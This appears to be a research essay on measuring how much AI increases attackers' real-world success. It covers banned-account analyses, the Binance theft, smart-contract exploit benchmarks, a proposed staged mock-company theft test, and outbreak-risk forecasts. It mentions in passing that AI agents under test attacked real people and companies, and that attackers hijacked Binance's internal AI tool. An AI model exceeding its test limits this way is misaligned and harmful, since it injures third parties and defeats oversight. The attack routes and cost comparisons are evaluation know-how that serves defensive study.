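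Guru, Moix and Klein (2026), in *Mapping AI-enabled cyber threats*, analysed 832 accounts that Anthropic had banned for malicious cyber activity between March 2025 and March 2026. They gave each account a risk score based on the user's profile, how much the model had contributed, and the actual or possible impact. Technical skill was part of the profile, so they removed it from the score before measuring how closely skill correlated with the rest. The correlation was only 0.28, so skill accounted for about 8% of the variation in the remaining score.

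This is weak evidence that AI makes up for a lack of skill. The score measures how worrying a case is, and Guru and colleagues say it does not predict whether an attack will succeed. Beginners may also score higher on the model's contribution because they need more help, which would lower the correlation even if experts did far more damage. The researchers could include only accounts whose activity they knew in enough detail.

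Most of these users wanted help with preparation. About two-thirds used Claude to develop malicious software, but only 54 of the 832, or 6.5%, used it to move from one computer to another inside a victim's network. Those 54 had higher risk scores on average than the other users. The low number could mean that few attackers got that far, that they did this part without AI, or that Claude was little help with it. The firewall attacker also had trouble at this stage.

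The share of accounts with at least a medium risk score rose from 33% in the first half of the year to 56% in the second. Guru and colleagues acknowledge that better detection may explain some of the rise. They also saw more people of low and moderate skill asking for help with live attacks.

### The Binance theft

On October 29, 2026, thieves took $6.34 billion from the cryptocurrency exchange Binance, according to Slashdot's *Binance Says Hackers Used Fake Job Interviews* (2026). The theft was a successful fixed-target attack. Roberts (2026), in *Binance will survive the $6.3 billion hack*, and other journalists attribute it to North Korean hackers, so it was not the work of beginners. It is still a useful comparison because people disagree about whether AI contributed much to it.

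The operation began in June. According to Binance, the attackers used a fake job interview and tampered software to compromise two engineers' computers, and eventually drained the money through a third engineer's. On October 20, they also hijacked an AI tool Binance used internally, which helped them get into two other engineers' computers.

Binance's founder, Changpeng Zhao, said after the theft that AI was making hacking "so much easier now", according to 24/7 Wall St.'s *Binance's $6.3 Billion Hack* (2026). Ori Segal, who runs the security company Cybore, disagreed about this case. In The Jerusalem Post's *Binance hack exposed risk from its own AI tools, expert says*, he argues that the only new element was that the victim had AI. The rest was a fake recruiter, malicious files, reused passwords and excessive access rights, he says, and "none of it required a model".

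Both have something to gain from their version. An exchange looks less negligent if its attackers had a powerful new tool, and Cybore benefits from emphasising fake interviews because it sells a system that looks for suspicious activity during video calls. Segal's claim is more specific and fits Binance's account better. Even if it is true, the attackers may have used AI for steps that did not require it, such as writing the recruiter's messages.

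Investigators sometimes infer that AI was used from the sophistication of an attack. After two cryptocurrency thefts in April totalling almost $600 million, an investigator at the forensics firm TRM Labs thought it highly likely that AI had helped, because the attacks were much more sophisticated than earlier ones, the Miami Herald reports. But a skilled group can also improve by practising or by hiring better people.

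If Segal is right, the Binance attackers reached their fixed target mainly by patiently deceiving a few employees. They spent more than four months on one difficult victim, whereas the firewall attacker gave up on such victims. A language model could do some of that work, such as inventing a recruiter and exchanging messages for weeks.

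## Measuring dangerous outcomes instead of single skills

In the October 2026 theft from Binance, the attackers used a fake job interview and tampered software to get into engineers' computers, according to the company. A test of exploit writing would have been a poor guide to that theft. To find out how likely such a theft is, a tester has to use outcome-based measurement, which means letting attackers use any method that works and counting how often they take the money or a harmless stand-in for it. The measurement must specify who is using the model, whom they are targeting and how large their budget is, because the model's danger depends on all three.

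### The quantity to measure

The basic measure is the difference between two probabilities:

Increase in risk = P(outcome with the AI system) − P(outcome without it)

Both probabilities are for the same actor, with the same resources and budget, facing the same defences. *Substantive Frontier Model Evaluation for Beginners*, a guide from the Washington think tank CSIS, recommends a similar approach, which it calls "distance to harm". The guide compares an actor's resources to the rungs of a ladder. A state with laboratories and trained staff already has most of the rungs, so an AI system that supplies one more may be enough for the state but useless to a novice.

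Testers need to fix each of these conditions before they see the results, because if they chose them afterward, they could make almost any model look safe or dangerous.

| Condition | What can go wrong if testers leave it open |
|---|---|
| Outcome | They can count a partial success, such as reading one file, as a breach or as harmless |
| Actor | Readers may apply a result for undergraduates to trained teams |
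| Resources and budget | A failure may only mean that the money, time or tokens ran out |
| Defences | A success may only mean that nobody was watching |
| AI system | A new scaffold or weaker safeguards can change the result under the same model name |
| Comparison without AI | Comparing each model with the previous one hides a gradual rise |

Defenders can use AI too, and CSIS recommends reporting whether a capability also helps them. If defenders have AI in only one of the two conditions being compared, the difference between the results combines the attacker's gain from AI with the defenders' gain.

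In *Evaluating Human-AI Safety*, Vaccaro, Song and colleagues (2026) propose a ratio instead of a difference, dividing what people achieve with AI by what they achieve without it. The two measures can rank dangers in opposite orders. If AI raises the chance of success from 0.1% to 0.5%, the ratio is 5, but only four more people succeed for every 1,000 who try. If AI raises it from 40% to 60%, the ratio is 1.5, but 200 more succeed. The ratio is infinite when nobody succeeds without AI, which Vaccaro and colleagues treat as a sign that the model has made something newly possible. That inference is risky in a small trial, because even if none of 50 people succeeds without AI, the true success rate could still be almost 6%. It is best to report both probabilities so that readers can calculate the measure they need.

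A second measure is the cost of the cheapest successful route. The cheapest success in a test may have been lucky, so testers should compare routes by Irregular's cost per success, which includes the cost of failed attempts. Suppose a bribe costs $5,000 and works 80% of the time, an exploit costs $400 and works 4% of the time, and a batch of deceptive emails costs $30 and works 1% of the time. On average, a success costs $6,250 with bribes, $10,000 with exploits and $3,000 with emails, so the emails are the cheapest route even though they are the least reliable.

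Now suppose an AI system writes the emails for $3 a batch, but they work only half as often. The expected cost of a success still falls from $3,000 to $600. An attacker with $300 to spend would have about a 39% chance of at least one success, up from 10%. Testers could also use the expected cost to estimate how many people could afford to attack. This measure assumes that the attacker can keep trying. For a fixed target that allows one attempt, testers could report the cheapest route that reaches a stated chance of success, such as 50%.

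### Existing approaches and what they leave out

Lukošiūtė and Swanda (2025) argue in *LLM Cyber Evaluations Don't Capture Real-World Risk* that a high benchmark score doesn't show whether attackers would use a capability or how much damage they would do with it. Their main example is phishing. Researchers had shown that language models write good phishing emails, but the FBI saw no notable increase in reported phishing in 2023, the year after ChatGPT came out. Another organisation's count dropped suddenly that spring, and it attributed the drop to the closure of a free service for registering web addresses. The difficulty of writing emails was probably not what had limited phishing. However, slow adoption of language models would also explain the figures, which stop in 2024.

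Lukošiūtė and Swanda then gave three chat models 100 realistic requests for technical help with attacks. The models complied with at least 90% of them and answered between a third and just over half correctly. Lukošiūtė and Swanda still rated the risk as moderate, because this kind of help mostly speeds up known techniques for people who already have some skill. The rating is a judgement, because nobody in the study attempted an attack. Their framework is a good list of what to look for, including costs and what attackers can already do with existing tools, but it does not measure an outcome.

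Google DeepMind tried to build attackers' costs into its tests. Rodriguez, Popa and colleagues (2025), in *A Framework for Evaluating Emerging Cyberattack Capabilities of AI*, argue that AI's main danger in this field is that it could make the expensive stages of an attack cheap. They chose seven typical kinds of attack based on more than 12,000 real attempts to use AI in cyberattacks, and proposed tracking the cost of these attacks much as statisticians track inflation with a basket of goods. They then identified the stages attackers find hardest and tested the relevant skills with 50 capture-the-flag tasks.

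The tested model, Gemini 2.0 Flash, is now old. It solved 11 of the 50 tasks. It succeeded on 40% of the tasks about operational security, which includes avoiding detection, but on only about 6% of those about exploiting vulnerabilities. A test of exploits alone would have missed the area where it did best.

The results are still success rates on separate skills, not costs. The types of challenge that Rodriguez and colleagues describe are all technical, although phishing is one of their seven attacks. They also call any stage that is hard for attackers a "bottleneck", but an AI agent's failure at a stage is reassuring only if every route to the dangerous outcome passes through it. The criminal who broke into 600 firewalls found exploits hard but got in without them.

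Quantitative risk models are meant to link an AI system's skills to the damage attackers could do with them. Murray, Quarks and colleagues (2025), in *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse*, built nine such models for the research organisation SaferAI. Each calculates an expected annual loss in dollars by multiplying the number of attackers, the attempts each one makes per year, the chance that an attempt succeeds and the damage from a success. Experts estimated how each factor would change if attackers had an AI system that could solve benchmark tasks of a given difficulty. *Mapping AI Benchmark Data to Quantitative Risk Estimates Through Expert Elicitation* (2025), an earlier pilot, used one benchmark this way and found that the AI systems of the time helped attackers slightly.

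In the newer models, the leading AI systems of late 2025 increased risk in seven of the nine scenarios. Nine human experts gave estimates for only one scenario, ransomware against small companies. For the others, Murray and colleagues had a language model play five different experts. Where they could compare the two, the human experts estimated much larger increases in risk, sometimes more than ten times larger. The estimated falls in risk in the other two scenarios may be partly an artefact, because the simulated experts tended to leave out the extreme values that had raised the average in the version without AI. Murray and colleagues advise against using the exact numbers for decisions.

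Murray and colleagues' method allows for some substitution. Within a step, it distinguishes attackers who can try every technique from those who have to choose one. If two independent techniques work 30% and 20% of the time, an attacker who can try both succeeds 44% of the time, and one who has to choose succeeds at most 30% of the time. But each model follows a single attack path and requires every step on it to succeed, so an attacker cannot switch to a different kind of attack. They also had no benchmark for social engineering, so their estimate for phishing, which showed the largest increase in risk of the nine scenarios, rests on tests of technical skill.

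The money an agent could steal is easier to measure when the target is a smart contract, a program that holds and transfers cryptocurrency automatically. Testers can copy a blockchain as it stood on a certain day, let an agent attack the copy and add up the money it steals. Xiao, Killian and colleagues did this in a project for Anthropic with 405 contracts that real attackers had exploited between 2020 and 2025. Ten models together exploited 207 of them, for $550.1 million in simulated money. The best three took up to $4.6 million from contracts that real attackers had exploited only after the models' training data ended.

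Measuring the money taken shows differences between agents that success rates do not show. GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.5 both solved a problem called FPC, but GPT-5 took $1.12 million and Opus 4.5 took $3.5 million because Opus 4.5 also attacked other places with the same flaw. Xiao and colleagues also ran agents on 2,849 recent contracts with no known flaws. GPT-5 found two new flaws, worth $3,694 in total, and its fees came to $3,476, so each success cost $1,738 on average and made an average profit of $109. This average cost per success is similar to the cost measure defined above, applied to one route.

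Totals in dollars can be misleading because a few large thefts dominate them. Two contracts accounted for 92% of the $4.6 million. *CyberChainBench* (Huang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) tested agents on 200 past exploits. On average, GPT-5.5 took 44% of what the original attacker had taken and GPT-5.4 took 43%, but their totals were $57.4 million and $25.3 million. A tester who saw only the totals would think one model was more than twice as good as the other. Real thefts are also uneven, with three hacks accounting for over two-thirds of the cryptocurrency stolen in 2025, according to Fortune (2025).

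Huang and colleagues also told the agents which function was vulnerable and what type of flaw it had. According to *Re-Evaluating EVMBench* (2026), discovering the flaw was the main obstacle in an earlier benchmark that checked exploits by changes in account balances. The $57.4 million is therefore the amount an agent could take with that help, at a cost of $2.39 per case.

The largest gap in these benchmarks is that they cover only code. Xiao and colleagues excluded thefts by social engineering or with stolen keys. *The $306M Phishing Tax* (2026), an article by the blockchain company BlockEden.xyz, gives figures from the security firm Hacken for the first quarter of 2026. Thieves took $482.6 million, of which $306 million, or 63%, came from phishing and social engineering. Flaws in smart contracts accounted for $86.2 million, or 18%. More than half of the quarter's losses came from one victim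 who gave an attacker the recovery phrase for a wallet. An agent that could not exploit smart contracts might still manage a theft like that.

Vaccaro and colleagues propose a design that comes closer to the full measure. They would compare people working alone, people working with AI, and the AI system working alone. Including the AI-only results would show whether people contributed anything or just passed on the model's answers. They would also test different scaffolds and computing budgets, since these affect what people can achieve. Current practice falls well short of this. Four of the nine evaluations in their review gave no sample size.

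Vaccaro and colleagues set inconsistent standards for proxy tasks. In one place, they suggest that results on a proxy should explain at least 25% of the variation in results on similar tasks. Elsewhere, they would accept a correlation of 0.25, which explains only about 6%. They also don't ask testers to record which route people took, so testers could find a large effect without learning what caused it.

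### A harmless test of a complete theft

A test can avoid some of these gaps by staging a whole crime that harms nobody. For example, the attacker could have five days to obtain a planted record from a mock company and submit the random code it contains. Each attempt has a new code, so nobody can succeed by guessing or by reusing an earlier answer.

About 30 volunteers play the company's staff. They agree beforehand that people and AI systems may try to deceive them at unannounced times over six months. Most of their calls and messages come from other volunteers playing ordinary customers, because staff who expected an attack in every message would be unrealistically hard to fool. The company holds no real personal data, and the testers explain each deception to the staff afterwards.

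Testing for dangerous outcomes could itself cause harm, especially given that agents under test attacked real people and companies in July 2026. The test should therefore have no connection to the open internet. Agents should work from a saved collection of web pages and a fixed library of tools, and they should be able to message only people who have consented. A supervisor should watch every attempt and be able to stop it. These limits make the test less realistic, since an agent cannot find an unexpected supplier or victim, but the added safety justifies them.

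Before the first attempt, two teams separately list possible routes and the steps they believe are bottlenecks. Comparing the lists gives a rough estimate of how many routes both teams missed. For example, one team might list ten routes and the other eight, with five on both lists. Using a method ecologists use to count animals, the estimated total is 10 × 8 ÷ 5, or 16. The teams have found 13 together, so about three are probably missing. This is an underestimate because people with similar training tend to overlook the same things.

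The rules then allow the substitutes that most tests forbid. Attackers may use any tool in the library, deceive any member of staff and hire volunteers at posted prices. They have $500 for everything, including the model's fees. Two security staff defend the company with ordinary software during ordinary working hours, and they follow the same instructions throughout.

The testers randomly assign people to work with or without AI, and a third set of attempts uses an agent alone. People without AI must also be allowed to hire helpers and deceive staff. Otherwise the difference in results between the groups would partly come from those permissions.

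Cost is a serious objection. If 10% of people succeed without AI and 30% with it, the testers need about 100 attempts in each group to have the 95% chance of detecting the difference that Vaccaro and colleagues recommend. The Boston laboratory trial cost about $12,000 per participant, and at that price two groups of 100 would cost about $2.5 million. A five-day task should cost less per person than eight weeks in a laboratory, though the testers would also have to pay the staff and defenders. Several developers could share one mock company and one group without AI, as long as nothing else about the company changed.

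Finding no difference would not be enough to declare a model safe. If ten of 100 people succeeded in each group, AI could still be raising the success rate by up to about 7 percentage points. Vaccaro and colleagues recommend equivalence tests, in which researchers decide beforehand how large an increase would be tolerable and must then show that the true increase is smaller.

Rare outcomes are even harder to measure, and detecting a rise from 1% to 5% would take about 470 attempts per group. Testers can reduce the number by testing the attack in two stages. If 5% of attempts get into the network, and 4% of new attempts that start from those positions reach the record, the overall chance of success is 0.2%, so a hundred complete attempts would most likely produce no successes. The new attempts should start from positions that attackers reached in the first stage, because how they got in affects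 what they can do next. This method works best for technical steps, because testers can restore a computer to an earlier state, but an employee may remember a conversation from a previous attempt.

For each attempt, the testers record the outcome, the cost, the route and any alarms. They give full credit for routes that nobody had listed. Then they close one route at a time and repeat the test. The table shows invented results for the agent working alone.

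| Change to the test | Successes in 100 attempts |
|---|---|
| All routes open | 30 |
| No exploitable software flaws | 29 |
| No hired helpers | 27 |
| No reused passwords | 26 |
| Staff never give out access | 21 |
| A second person must approve every release of a record | 1 |

Suppose 18 of the original 30 successes came from deceiving staff. Closing that route prevents only nine of them, because the agent finds another way in the other nine. The difference between 18 and nine directly measures substitution. A developer with only the logs would think that training the staff could prevent 60% of the thefts, when it would prevent 30%.

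The approval rule is close to a bottleneck, since almost every successful route must get past it. A drop from 30 successes to 1 is far too large to be chance, so 100 attempts are enough to find a bottleneck. They are too few to rank the other routes, because reliably distinguishing 30% from 21% would take nearly 500 attempts under each condition. Closing one route at a time can also miss two that are interchangeable, so testers should close some pairs together, starting with likely pairs from the logs.

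Tests that involve people are hard to repeat. Staff who have been fooled once become more careful, and one careless person at a help desk can let in every attacker. Running the groups in random order spreads the effects of learning across them, and using several small companies is better than using one large one. Results vary even in simpler tests. In Anthropic's trials of weapons-acquisition plans, included in Vaccaro and colleagues' review, apparently the same model, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, had a ratio of 2.1 in one trial and 1.5 in a later one. Testers should publish the range of results across companies as well as the average.

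### Outcomes too grave to stage

Researchers can't stage a pandemic or attack a real power station, but they can test a harmless part of the route to such an outcome and estimate how much the result changes the overall risk. The result depends heavily on which part they test. CSIS cites a study in which non-experts with AI had 4.7 times the odds of writing a feasible protocol for recovering a virus, but the Boston trial, where people had to do the laboratory work, found no significant effect.

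The Forecasting Research Institute asked people to take the second step, from a trial result to the risk of an outbreak. In *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, Parry, Williams and colleagues surveyed 77 people before the Boston trial's results were available. They were 30 superforecasters (people with a record of accurate predictions), 30 biosecurity experts and 17 virologists. Each predicted how many novices would complete all three core tasks.

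| Median prediction | Internet only | Internet and AI |
|---|---|---|
| Superforecasters | 8% | 16% |
| Virologists | 30% | 40% |
| All 77 forecasters | 12% | 27% |
| Actual result | 6.6% | 5.2% |

The biosecurity experts' predictions fell between those of the other two groups. Virologists made the worst predictions even though they know the work best, perhaps because they have forgotten how hard it is for a beginner. The groups were small, so the ranking is uncertain.

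Parry and colleagues also asked for the probability that people would cause a disease outbreak in 2028, by accident or on purpose, that killed at least 100,000 people or did $1 trillion in damage. The median answer was 0.3%, and the middle half of the answers ran from 0.005% to 1%, a 200-fold range. After learning the trial's results, 26 of the 65 people who answered again lowered their forecast, 30 kept it and nine raised it. The median fell to 0.2%.

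The forecasters then imagined a repeat of the trial in which 25% of people with AI succeeded, compared with 5% of those without. Their median estimate of the outbreak risk rose from 0.3% to 0.7%, so a fivefold higher success rate in the laboratory roughly doubled the estimated risk. This is plausible because novices with better laboratory skills would still have other steps to complete, and the definition includes accidents in professional laboratories, which novices do not affect. If half of the people with AI succeeded, the median estimate was 1.3%.

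These figures are opinions rather than measurements. They will be almost impossible to check, because a year without an outbreak is likely whether the true risk is 0.1% or 1%. The forecasts became more alike in the second survey, but the forecasters had seen each other's answers by then, so their agreement is weak evidence of accuracy. The predictions about trials are easier to check. The median forecast was that 7% of novices with AI would complete the core tasks if the trial were repeated in 2026, and 11% in 2030. Parry and colleagues note that AI has tended to improve on benchmarks faster than forecasters expected.

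Even so, estimates like these are better than leaving the link between a trial result and a catastrophe unstated. A developer who calls a trial result reassuring has already made such an estimate, and writing it down as a number lets other people dispute it.

### Skill tests as early warning

Another objection to outcome tests is that they warn too late. Murray and colleagues point out that a trial can only measure a system that already exists. The Boston trial also took more than a year. If a developer waited for agents to rob a mock company before preparing safeguards, criminals might have similar agents by the time the safeguards were ready.

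Developers have good reason to keep skill tests. A developer can run them in hours on every version of a model, and a sudden rise in exploit writing or virology scores is worth investigating even if nobody knows yet how attackers would use it. Lukošiūtė and Swanda discuss this argument as the main alternative to their own view. They accept that any framework for assessing risk will miss things, but think researchers with limited time still have to set priorities.

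A high score should lead to an outcome test, but a low score should not cancel one that was already due.

Vaccaro and colleagues suggest using past trials to predict uplift from benchmark scores, so that developers would need new trials only for spot checks or when the prediction crosses a limit. The idea is sensible, but few trials use the same task, and fitting a formula with several benchmarks requires many trials that do. The formula would also tend to fail when a new tool or scaffold changed the route to the outcome, since the benchmark scores might stay the same.

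Skill tests also help explain an outcome. In Rodriguez and colleagues' tests, Gemini 2.0 Flash often failed because it made simple errors in its commands or kept trying small variations of the same idea. Software that checks commands could fix the errors fairly easily, but fixing poor strategy might require a better model. So if two agents never rob the mock company, one may still be much closer to doing so than the other.

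*Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung, 2024) recommends that developers decide which scores are too high by starting from a risk threshold, a limit on how likely and how severe a harm may be. For example, a company might limit how many percentage points its model may add to the chance of a certain amount of economic damage from cybercrime. An outcome test measures this same difference in probability. The company would then work out which capabilities would push the risk over the limit and use them as its capability thresholds.

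Other industries already set limits on risk. In US aviation, the chance of a failure that prevents safe flight and landing should be no more than one in a billion per hour of flight. The UK's nuclear regulator considers a member of the public's annual risk of death unacceptable if it is above one in 10,000 and broadly acceptable if it is below one in a million. Both industries have far better data on failures than AI developers do.

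For this reason, Koessler and colleagues would base decisions mainly on capability thresholds until risk estimates improve. Risk thresholds would still make it harder for a company to decide that a risk is acceptable after seeing the result. But companies would have an incentive to produce low risk estimates, which is a good reason to have outsiders run the trials. Koessler and colleagues think regulators, not companies, are the most legitimate people to decide how much risk is too much.

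The forecasts of outbreak risk show how the calculation might work. Suppose a regulator allowed AI to add at most 0.1 percentage points to the yearly risk of a major outbreak. The median forecaster put the risk at 0.3% if 5% of novices with AI succeeded in the laboratory, and at 0.7% if 25% did. If the risk rises steadily between those points, the limit corresponds to a success rate of about 10%. A developer could then look for the benchmark scores at which models begin to help novices that much, and set its capability threshold somewhat below them. Forecasters disagree so widely that the 10% figure could easily be far too high or too low, but the regulator could revise it after each new trial.
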